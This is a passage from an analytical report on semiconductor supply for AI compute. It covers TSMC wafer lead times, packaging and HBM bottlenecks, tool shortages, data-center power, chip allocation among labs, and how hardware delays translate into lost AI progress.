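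| 3 years | 410 | 220 | 1.86 | 54% |
| 5 years | 1,049 | 371 | 2.82 | 35% |

Each additional year of lead time multiplies the ratio by 1.23. A better forecast can lower the ratio as much as a shorter lead time can. If the foundry planned for 40% growth instead of 30%, the ratio after three years would be 1.49, about the same as if it had kept the 30% forecast and cut the lead time to two years.

If the foundry spends a year doubting the demand, new factories are delayed as much as they would be by an extra year of construction. Suppose the foundry needs a year to accept that demand is growing by 60%, and only then approves more factories. They open at the end of the fourth year, when demand is 2.29 times capacity.

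A long lead time also makes overbuilding worse. If the foundry plans for 30% growth a year and demand grows by only 10%, after three years capacity has risen from 100 to 220 and demand from 100 to 133, so about 39% of capacity stands idle. With a lead time of one year, about 15% would stand idle. This is one reason for a foundry to be cautious when its factories take a long time to build.

The 60% and 30% are only examples. TSMC's growth forecast for AI accelerators is in the mid-to-high fifties in percentage terms, and in October it said that growth would probably exceed this, according to AlphaSense. If TSMC planned AI capacity for 57% growth and demand grew by 80%, demand would be 1.51 times capacity after three years, so about a third of it would be unmet even with a very optimistic plan.

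The formula also applies only if supply and demand start equal, and in 2026 they didn't. If demand was already 30% above supply, as analysts assumed in July, the first example would end with demand at 2.42 times capacity. But some of the unmet demand would disappear over three years, because customers would change their plans or find the compute too expensive.

### What TSMC can speed up

Wei said that for 2026 and 2027, TSMC was concentrating on getting more output from its existing factories. The company has several ways to do this but has published few figures for them.

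TSMC is converting N5 tools in Taiwan to make N3 wafers. This is faster than building a factory because the building and many of the machines are already there. But converting tools reduces N5 output, and the same machines make fewer N3 wafers because each one needs more processing steps. If TSMC converted capacity for 5,000 N5 wafers a month into capacity for 4,000 N3 wafers, making the cluster's wafers would take four to eight months. N5 customers would lose 5,000 wafers a month from lines that were also full.

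Another method is to get more wafers from each tool, for instance by reducing the time it stands idle between batches. The only figure Wei gave was that TSMC's own use of AI had improved productivity by 1% or 2%. For every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, this would add 12,000 to 24,000 wafers a year, enough for between a third of a gigawatt and 1.4 gigawatts. TSMC has little unused capacity to fill. Its utilization was 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026, so running every line at its full rated capacity would have added at most 3.5%.

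TSMC also moves work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. Many steps in making an N3 chip don't need the newest machines, so an older line with spare capacity can do some of them. How much this adds to output depends on which machines are limiting production. If the limit is N3's most advanced lithography machines, an N7 line can't help. TSMC is also closing two old factories that use smaller wafers, and plans to use the space to support leading-edge production.

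The foundry may also be able to open a factory early. Between April and October 2026, the expected start of production in Arizona moved from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year. That gained at most a few months, and the building was already finished.

TSMC's revenue shows roughly how much these measures can achieve together. Between January and October 2026, the company raised its growth forecast for the year from close to 30% to about 44%, which added about $17 billion, or 11%, to the expected total. No factory approved after January could have contributed, so the extra revenue must have come from existing factories, N2 lines that TSMC was already starting up, or higher prices and a more expensive mix of chips. The January forecast may also have been too cautious. So 11% is probably a generous estimate of how far TSMC can raise wafer output above its plans within a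 year.

Output at a single node can grow much faster if TSMC has planned for it. N3 revenue rose by about 60% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, before any of the new N3 factories had opened. N5 revenue also rose by about 11% over the same period, so the N3 growth can't have come only from capacity taken from N5. Higher prices probably explain part of the growth, and tools that TSMC had ordered earlier for its existing buildings may explain much of the rest. A buyer who looks only at the opening dates of new factories could therefore underestimate the supply for 2027.

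### What it cannot speed up

Wei said in July that there were "no shortcuts" to a new node. TSMC plans to begin risk production of A14 (early runs before the process is fully proven) in 2027 and volume production in 2028. More money in 2026 would do little to bring this forward, and a designer that chose A14 for the 2029 cluster would almost certainly miss the date. Adding capacity to an existing node is quicker because it skips the development work, which helps explain why TSMC is building more N3 factories.

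A foundry can rush a few urgent batches by moving them to the front of the queue at each machine, but other batches then wait longer and the factory's total output doesn't rise. Rushing may save weeks for a test chip or the first samples of a new accelerator, but it can't supply the tens of thousands of wafers that a large cluster may need.

Buyers can't easily save time by switching foundries, either. According to SemiWiki, which covers the chip industry, N3 has no competition from other foundries. By Wei's January estimates, moving to another manufacturer's technology would take three to five years, so a designer that started in December 2026 would finish between late 2029 and late 2031.

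TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* predicted in April 2026 that supply would probably remain tight for the next three years, despite TSMC's efforts. That period ends in spring 2029, a few months after the cluster is due to start.

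## Parts, tools and buildings that must be ready together

A cluster can be late even if TSMC delivers every wafer on time. Each accelerator also needs packaging, memory, network connections and a place in a building with power. Different companies supply these on different schedules.

### The scarcest input sets the total

The table shows an imaginary year's supply for one design of accelerator.

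| Input | Supply in the year | Needed for each accelerator | Accelerators it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 100,000 | 1/14 of a wafer | 1.4 million |
| Advanced packaging | 1.2 million packages | 1 package | 1.2 million |
| HBM | 8 million stacks | 8 stacks | 1.0 million |
| Optical network parts | 3.3 million | 3 | 1.1 million |
| Powered buildings | 1.95 gigawatts | 1.5 kilowatts | 1.3 million |

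To find how many accelerators the industry can put to work, divide the supply of each input by the amount each accelerator needs, and take the smallest result:

usable accelerators = smallest of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per accelerator)

Here the answer is 1.0 million, because HBM runs out first. If TSMC made another 50,000 wafers, that number would not change, and the extra dies would sit in storage. Extra packaging, optical parts or buildings would not raise it either.

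Extra HBM would help only until something else ran out. With 40% more HBM, the industry would have enough memory for 1.4 million accelerators but optical parts for only 1.1 million, so it would gain just 10% more accelerators. To use all the wafers, it would also need 27% more optical parts, 17% more packaging and 8% more powered buildings in the same year.

The rule applies at every date as well as to yearly totals. If the last tenth of the HBM comes three months late, a tenth of the accelerators go into use three months late. Designers can loosen the rule over a year or two, for example by creating a version with less memory, but they have few such options once a chip is in production.

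A schedule that depends on many inputs is also less reliable than any one of them. If each of the five inputs has a 90% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is only 59%. Real delays often share a cause, such as a jump in AI demand, so the true chance is probably higher than 59%, but it can't be higher than 90%.

The wafer figure in the table is based on SemiAnalysis's estimates of what would happen if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 N3 smartphone wafers to AI. Those roughly 109,000 wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips or 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or about 14 TPUs or six Rubins per wafer. That is far fewer than the 30 a wafer would yield without defects. Defects probably explain part of the difference, and the estimates may also allow for the CPUs and network chips that go with each accelerator.

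At 14 TPUs per wafer, 1 gigawatt would take about 36,000 to 73,000 wafers, roughly twice the number used above. The cluster due in January 2029 would then need 7 to 15 months of production at 5,000 wafers a month, instead of 3 to 7.

### Packaging

Packaging lines cost less than wafer factories and take less time to build, yet TSMC was short of them in July 2026, when Wei said packaging was limiting customers' growth. He also said the gap between supply and demand was "bigger" for packaging, apparently meaning bigger than for wafers.

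Four months earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. It explained that TSMC plans its packaging around the number of N3 wafers it expects to make, because packaging lines are useless without wafers. The shortage has since returned, possibly because TSMC spent 2026 getting more wafers out of its existing factories and had planned its packaging lines for a smaller output. Accelerator packages are also getting larger, so each one takes up more of a line's capacity.

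TSMC can respond fairly quickly. Its 2026 budget for packaging, testing and related work is roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, and Wei said it moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear. It is also developing a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, but as of July the alternative needed about another year to mature.

Some of the work can go to other companies. Nvidia once used the packaging company Amkor for H200 GPUs meant for China, according to SemiAnalysis. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that the shortage was pushing demand to other foundries and to companies that assemble and test chips. Wei welcomed the help, even from competitors such as Intel, because TSMC can sell more wafers if someone else packages them.

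Even so, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) forecasts that both wafers and packaging will remain in short supply through 2028. TSMC's plans for Arizona include two packaging plants, but it has no firm schedule for much of that investment.

### Memory

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and they make ordinary memory in the same factories. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis expected this ratio to rise to nearly four with HBM4, the generation used in Rubin.

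Each accelerator also needs more HBM than before. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the first version of Blackwell, the previous generation, and SemiAnalysis expected Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin. If the supply of HBM doubled while each accelerator needed four times as much, there would be enough for only half as many accelerators, although each would be more powerful.

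By March 2026, ordinary memory had become so expensive that its profit margins were close to or above those on HBM, which gave memory makers less reason to switch wafers to HBM. SemiAnalysis expected buyers to pay more for any extra HBM. Nvidia's $160 billion of memory commitments by August fit this prediction, though the total includes other kinds of memory.

AI servers need a lot of that ordinary memory too. Each CPU in a Vera Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation. The rack's 36 CPUs therefore have about 55 terabytes, compared with about 21 terabytes of HBM on its 72 GPUs. If HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, ordinary memory accounts for about 40% of the memory wafers the rack needs. A memory maker that moved too much capacity to HBM could leave the racks short of ordinary memory.

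Buyers have to order HBM early. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that going from the first wafer step to a finished stack takes more than two quarters. For the 2029 cluster, the last memory has to arrive by July 2028, so memory manufacturers would have to start making it before the end of 2027, at least two months before TSMC starts the last processor wafers.

SemiAnalysis didn't expect the memory shortage to ease soon, because memory makers lacked factory space. Memory makers are now buying machines quickly. ASML expects its sales of systems to them to grow by more than 75% in 2026, and its sales of systems for making advanced processors to grow by more than 25%, according to Statementdog's summary of its July call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Since the machines need finished buildings and time to start up, much of the extra output will probably come in 2027 or later.

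### Boards, optics, testers and power chips

Cheaper parts can also delay an accelerator. EconoTimes reported that Broadcom has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply. Optical components carry data between racks as light, and a large cluster needs huge numbers of them.

A shortage of optical parts can partly be a shortage of wafers. SemiAnalysis noted that the faster network in Rubin systems uses optical links with 3-nanometer signal processors, so these processors compete with the GPUs for TSMC's N3 lines. TSMC has also started production of COUPE, its technology for putting optical connections closer to the processor. Wei expects COUPE to become fairly important over the next few years because it saves power. But it will make networks more dependent on TSMC.

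Substrates come from specialists such as Ibiden and Unimicron. Demand for substrates grows faster than the number of accelerators because each new package tends to be larger. Nvidia is paying several suppliers to expand and expects the extra supply in 2027 and 2028.

Testers are machines that check whether a chip works, and most of the advanced ones come from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the US. A larger chip has more circuits to test, and a faulty die can ruin a package full of expensive memory if nobody catches it before assembly. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed more testers than TSMC had expected, and that testers were in short supply, so TSMC had to spend more on them.

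He also named power-management chips, which control the electricity supplied to other chips. TSMC makes these with technologies more than 20 years old, such as 90-nanometer. Most other chips made with older technologies weren't in especially short supply, because demand for consumer products was weak. TSMC's newest factories can't fix the shortage of power-management chips, and a buyer who tracks only N3 and N2 won't anticipate it.

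TSMC has not said when the shortages of testers and power chips will end. Production capacity for these should be easier to add than a leading-edge factory, and a company waiting to complete a rack worth millions of dollars can afford to pay much more for a missing board. But the supplier still needs to know about the demand early enough to order its own materials and machines.

### CPUs that use the same wafers

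In a Vera Rubin rack, the CPUs use N3 just as the GPUs do, and so does the switch chip that connects the GPUs.

SemiAnalysis expected AI-related chips, including CPUs and network chips, to take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. So far, AI has grown partly by taking wafers from phones and PCs. At 86%, there would be little left to take, so most further growth would have to come from new capacity.

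The number of CPUs per GPU has also been rising. Suppose a GPU takes one unit of wafer area and its share of a CPU takes 0.2, for a total of 1.2. If the number of CPUs per GPU doubles, the total rises to 1.4, and the same wafers support 14% fewer GPUs. A forecast that converts N3 wafers into GPUs at a fixed rate would overestimate the number of GPUs.

### The machines inside the factory

Labs and cloud companies can sign contracts with each other, but new wafer capacity depends on toolmakers they rarely deal with, such as ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. How these toolmakers respond in 2026 is the clearest test of whether demand for AI compute reaches the foundry's suppliers.

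At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how much equipment it would need for 2026. It raised that estimate to 1.5 times the original in the first quarter of 2026 and to 1.9 times the original in July, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese report on a speech by TSMC senior vice president Jeffrey Hou. Hou said TSMC was building nearly 20 factories at once, four to five times its usual number, and that workers and tools were both in short supply.

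TSMC's capex budget, measured at the midpoint of its forecasts, rose by only about 15% between January and July. TSMC may be ordering many of the tools in 2026 but paying for them later. But a tool maker could also suspect order inflation when a forecast nearly doubles in about seven months while the customer's budget rises by 15%. Tool makers have good reason to be careful, because the chipmaker in Terwiesch and colleagues' study canceled almost half of its soft orders.

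TSMC's statements about tools were inconsistent. In June, Wei told shareholders that equipment was short and that it would be "a long time before we can meet customer demand" (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). On a July 16 call, Huang, the finance chief, said that TSMC worked with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Wei said on the same call that TSMC was paying inflated prices for tools, which usually means that they are scarce.

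Wei was blunter on December 4, at a ceremony for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona. He told customers he had no more wafers to share. He said TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers "because they did not give us enough tools", according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). He picked out ASML's chief executive Christophe Fouquet, Lam Research's chief executive Tim Archer and Prabu Raja, who runs Applied Materials' chip equipment business, in the audience. He joked that customers should remember their faces and press them for wafers instead of TSMC. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, answered that she couldn't leave the stage without asking for more, 张 reported.

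Wei was joking, and it suits TSMC to have customers blame someone else. But he ended by saying seriously that TSMC was still expanding and that the tool makers "continue to be short of delivery". Huang may have been right in July if TSMC's plan then included only tools that suppliers had promised, and demand or the delivery dates changed afterwards.

The ceremony didn't bring new money either. Wei mentioned another $100 billion of US investment, and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC later told Reuters that Wei's $100 billion was the same sum it had announced in July, so its official total for Arizona is still $265 billion, according to 张.

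ASML's statements support Wei's complaint. The company makes two main kinds of machine for advanced chips: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and immersion machines, which use older technology for less demanding layers. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 immersion machines in 2026. It planned to increase both numbers by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* gives these increases as numbers of machines.

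| Year | Standard EUV machines | Immersion machines | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 | Existing capacity |
| 2027 | 85 | 170 | Planned |
| 2028 | 110 | 220 | Under study |

By October, Fouquet was saying that ASML's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would no longer fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

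Demand for AI compute reached the tool makers, and they responded. ASML announced its increase for 2027 within about half a year of TSMC's first revision. But the additional machines will arrive a year or more after that, and the tool makers' own component shortages could delay them further.

Most of the extra machines will come too late for the 2029 cluster, whose last wafers have to start in March 2028. A machine that ASML ships in 2028 can't help, because TSMC still has to install it, test it and raise output. A quicker option is to buy ASML's upgrades, which let existing machines process more wafers. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, above its forecast, which suggests that chipmakers are doing this.

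Memory makers also buy ASML's new machines, so a machine used to relieve the HBM shortage may be one less for TSMC to make processors with. AI accelerators need both HBM and processors, so several of the inputs in the table above depend on the same limited supply of machines.

Sources disagree about whether tools or buildings limit TSMC more. SemiAnalysis wrote in March that TSMC couldn't add enough N3 capacity for two years because it lacked cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the tools stand. TechSpot concluded in December that machines had replaced construction speed as the limit. Both may have been right at the time, since TSMC finished some buildings in between, but Hou still described a shortage of workers in September. Each new factory needs both a building and tools, so the limit may differ from site to site.

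### Chips that wait for power

Accelerators can also be ready before the data center is. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2025 that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. He said Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

That month, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because a company building a data center for it had fallen behind schedule. It lowered its capex forecast much more, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. The affected customer agreed to later delivery and kept the full value of the contract, so demand hadn't fallen, though a supplier who saw only the capex figure might have thought it had.

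A finished building can also lack power. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility couldn't supply them. Each was designed for about 48 megawatts, and the utility expected to finish upgrading its network in 2028. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied that any site it needed for its contract was late.

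The June report on unbuilt US data centers suggests that the problem continued in 2026. The delay in Microsoft's GPU capacity is weaker evidence, because the company could have been short of chips rather than power or buildings.

Power equipment also has long lead times. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, nearly as long as TSMC needs to build a factory. If that wait still applied, a company opening a data center in November 2028 would have had to order its transformer in about May 2026. Some companies avoid part of the wait by generating power on site. Elon Musk's xAI used mobile gas turbines to help power its first large cluster when it started up in Memphis in 2024, but these turbines cost more to run than a grid connection and can lead to disputes over pollution.

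Idle accelerators are expensive. If the owner of the roughly $35 billion of TPU systems that Anthropic leases writes them off over five years, leaving them idle for six months costs about $3.5 billion before interest. An empty building costs less per month, since most of the money in an AI data center goes to the machines. A cloud company that can't have the chips and the building ready at the same time would therefore rather have the building ready first. When chips are scarce, though, it may accept chips as soon as they are available to avoid losing its place in the queue.

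Chips and power can run short at the same time, because one company may have spare power while another has spare chips. Suppose company A has 100 accelerators and power for 60, while company B has 60 accelerators and power for 100. Together they have 160 accelerators and power for 160, but only 120 can run. A could rent space from B, but contracts, network designs and customers' security requirements can make this difficult. Industry totals for chips and power therefore overestimate usable compute, even if both totals are correct. TSMC's inspections of data centers should reduce this mismatch, but they can't remove it.

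### How the bottleneck has moved

The input that companies complain about most has changed several times since the AI boom began.

| Date | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | CoWoS packaging | Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman |
| November 2025 | Powered buildings | Nadella |
| January 2026 | TSMC's wafers | Wei |
| March 2026 | N3 wafers, with memory next | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | Packaging, with wafers also very short | Wei |
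| December 2026 | Factory tools | Wei |

In 2023, Liu said that TSMC could meet only about 80% of the demand for CoWoS packaging, and expected the shortage to end in about a year and a half. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and by March 2026 SemiAnalysis considered wafers the bigger problem, but four months later packaging was limiting customers again.

The table is a rough history. Nadella was describing Microsoft's position and Wei was describing TSMC's, and another company could have had a different problem on the same day. Wafers, packaging and memory were all in short supply for much of 2026. But the changes in the table follow from how companies plan. TSMC avoids building packaging capacity for wafers that won't exist, and a cloud company avoids paying for buildings it can't fill. Each tries to have just enough of its own input to match the scarcest one. When the scarcest input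 becomes more plentiful, there is little spare supply of the others, so one of them soon becomes the new limit.

Some inputs also take longer to expand than others, and these tend to stay short for longer. TSMC, for example, can add packaging sooner than it can add wafers from a new factory. Inputs that can be expanded quickly still run short temporarily whenever wafer output beats the plan. Tools, factories and power connections are therefore more likely to limit compute in 2029, while shortages of testers and circuit boards could also limit it next spring.

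This creates a problem no supplier can solve alone. In the first table, a memory maker that expects optical parts for only 1.1 million accelerators has no reason to make HBM for 1.4 million. The maker of optical parts, which expects HBM for only 1.0 million, has no reason to expand at all. Both would gain if they expanded together, but each would lose money if it expanded alone. Nvidia can help because it buys all these parts and can promise each supplier that the others are expanding too. But it can make that promise only for parts it has already paid for or ordered, and it doesn't order ASML's machines.

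## Who receives scarce chips, and what a delay does to frontier AI

When chips are scarce, companies at three points in the supply chain have to decide who gets them, which the industry calls allocation. TSMC divides its wafers among chip designers, designers divide their accelerators among cloud companies, and cloud companies divide their machines between their own products and outside labs. These companies say little about their rules, but their choices in 2026 reveal some of them.

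### How TSMC divides its wafers

A foundry could divide its output in several ways. Suppose it can make 120 units this year. Designer A received 80 units last year and now wants 120, while designer B received 20 and now wants 60.

| Rule | A receives | B receives | Share of B's need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to last year's volume | 96 | 24 | 40% |
| In proportion to this year's orders | 80 | 40 | 67% |
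| Prepaid orders first, if B has prepaid for 50 | 70 | 50 | 83% |

Lee and colleagues recommended allocating scarce goods according to past sales, because buyers then gain nothing by inflating their orders. But this rule is the worst of the three for a fast-growing chip designer and for any lab that relies on its chips.

TSMC seems to consider more than past volume when it allocates wafers. SemiAnalysis called it a "kingmaker" for N3 wafers and found that AI customers had clear priority over makers of phones and PCs in 2026. It gave three reasons: TSMC earns more from each AI accelerator because accelerators are larger and need more complex packaging, they have driven most of TSMC's growth, and the labs' long contracts make future demand easier to predict. A lab's contract with a cloud company can therefore help a chip designer get wafers.

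Early design work matters too, because a designer has to choose N3 years before it knows how scarce the wafers will be.

Less is known about prepayment, since TSMC doesn't say whether customers who pay to reserve capacity move ahead of others.

Price plays a small part in deciding who receives scarce chips. *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) put the planned increases at 5% to 10%, and *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) put the increase for N3 alone at 15%. If an N3 wafer costs about $20,000, a 15% increase adds $3,000, or about $500 for each of the six Rubin GPUs it yields. Each GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so few AI buyers would order less because of the increase, and TSMC would still have to choose among them.

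### Who gained wafers in 2026

TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode. At 14 TPUs per wafer, Anthropic's order for 3.5 gigawatts would take about 10,000 to 21,000 wafers a month for a year, or 6% to 13% of that capacity. One lab's order can therefore noticeably reduce the capacity left for other customers.

Google moved its accelerators to N3 before Nvidia and Amazon did. Its TPUs were in production on N3 in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected a huge increase in their volume in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's demand.

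Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reported that the phone-chip makers were all upgrading their best products to 2-nanometer technology, mainly to avoid the crowded 3-nanometer lines. This gives them only temporary relief, since AI chips will move to 2-nanometer technology too.

Apple, which has used N3 for its phone and Mac processors, remains one of TSMC's most important customers. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging. They also said Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, had gained N3 capacity after sending TSMC more AI chip designs to manufacture. This fits the idea that finished designs help a customer get wafers, but the sources were anonymous and Chen doesn't say how many wafers Amazon gained.

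The division of packaging capacity between chip companies may also change. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expected AMD to use more CoWoS packaging in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. Nvidia could still get more chips with a smaller share if total capacity grew enough. For example, if TSMC's packaging capacity grew by 40% and Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 55%, Nvidia would get 28% more packaging.

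### From the chip designer to the lab

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centers that weren't ready. A cloud company with spare power can therefore receive chips before a larger rival that is still building its data centers. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to supply smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave, because its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design competing accelerators and the smaller clouds mostly don't.

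The cloud company then has to choose between outside customers and its own products. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that Microsoft first met the needs of its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and its research teams. Customers of its Azure cloud got what remained. She said Azure would have grown faster if it had received all the new GPUs.

Google divides its computing power for machine learning more evenly, with about half going to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This half includes the capacity Google rents to others and businesses' use of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend videos.

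A lab's contract limits how far a cloud company can favor itself, but the lab still has to wait for machines that haven't arrived. An outside lab also has some bargaining power. Thompson argued in April 2026 that a company that controls demand will have power over supply, even when compute is scarce. For example, SpaceXAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, a competitor. Colossus 1 made up roughly half of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

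### Why labs feel a shortage differently

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could do the same work. The table shows its estimates for the end of 2025. The range for DeepMind comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

| Lab | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) | Main source of compute at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, largely from Microsoft |
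| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million | Google's own TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |

DeepMind has the most secure position. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, so it doesn't depend on Nvidia's allocation, and it can move machines from other uses to DeepMind. But Google still needs TSMC's wafers, and it has promised Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind, a large amount of TPU capacity that DeepMind won't be able to use.

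Anthropic rents computing capacity from several companies and uses three kinds of accelerator: TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Its April 2026 agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If a fault delayed one of these chips, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others, though its engineers have to adapt their software to each kind.

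OpenAI depended on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and even that year about 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* took this figure from OpenAI's leaked accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI has since signed with several other cloud companies, so it now depends less on Microsoft.

A lab that splits its order among several suppliers is more likely to have some of its new capacity arrive late, but less likely to have all of it arrive late. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of delivering late, and the delays are independent. A lab with one supplier has a 20% chance of receiving none of its new capacity on time. A lab that splits its order equally among three has a 49% chance that at least one part is late, but less than a 1% chance that all of it is. On average, both labs get 80% of their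 new capacity on time.

This protection is much weaker when the delays have a common cause. For instance, a shortage of N3 wafers can delay all of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

Labs can also take compute from other users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and want to quadruple their compute in a year. They would need 27% of the world's total by the end of the year if that total triples, or 32% if a chip shortage limits it to 2.5 times its starting level. With enough money, they could still reach their target, and smaller AI companies would bear the shortage. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

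The two labs' computing power can't keep growing faster than the world total for long. Epoch AI calculated that if it continues to grow a third faster, the labs will use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, their growth will depend almost entirely on how many chips the industry can make.

### What labs use their compute for

A lab uses compute for final training runs, research experiments and serving users. Late chips affect them differently.

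The training runs are smaller than many people assumed. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. A reply to the post pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

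An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If Anthropic had 1 million H100s running at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about three days, and ten such runs would take 8% of a year. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, and at 10% of full speed each run would take 12 days, but Anthropic also had much more compute by late 2026 than at the start of the year. Late chips are therefore unlikely to stop a lab from training a model with 10^26 operations. They would matter more for a run of 10^27 operations, which would occupy all 1 million H100s for about a month at 40% of full speed.

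By Downing's account, serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill. If final training runs took around a tenth, more than half of the bill went to experiments and other research. This is a rough estimate because the split between experiments and final runs isn't public.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and that research carried out by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical.

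When compute runs short, customers may notice first. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers who faced usage limits and outages because the company's capacity hadn't kept up. Part of the reason is that Anthropic reserves a minimum level of compute for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described this policy on a podcast, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

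Keeping to this minimum is expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to the investment research site Sacra. If a third of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent on them brought in about $6. An additional dollar might bring in less, but this return helps explain why Anthropic paid so much for short-term compute in the third quarter.

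The shortage customers face could get worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. New chips are especially useful for running AI agents. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. At those rates, a six-month delay would cut the world's capacity for agents on a given date by a factor of 2.1, but general computing power by a factor of only 1.6.

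### How much progress a six-month delay costs

If a lab's hardware grows threefold a year and all its new chips arrive six months late, then on any given date the lab planned to have about 1.73 times as much hardware as it has. This is because hardware that triples in a year grows by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.73, in six months.

But the lab also finds better algorithms, which let it train an equally good model with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then compared models within families that shared a training method but used different amounts of compute, to see how much compute alone raises the score. They credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Their central estimate was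 that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of "effective compute", which is 3 × 6 = 18-fold a year. If hardware grows by a factor h and algorithms improve by a factor a each year, then:

progress lost = length of delay × ln h ÷ (ln h + ln a)

With h = 3 and a = 6, a six-month delay sets the lab back by 6 × 1.10 ÷ (1.10 + 1.79), or about 2.3 months, at each level of effective compute. The setback is shorter than the delay because the lab's algorithms keep improving while it waits.

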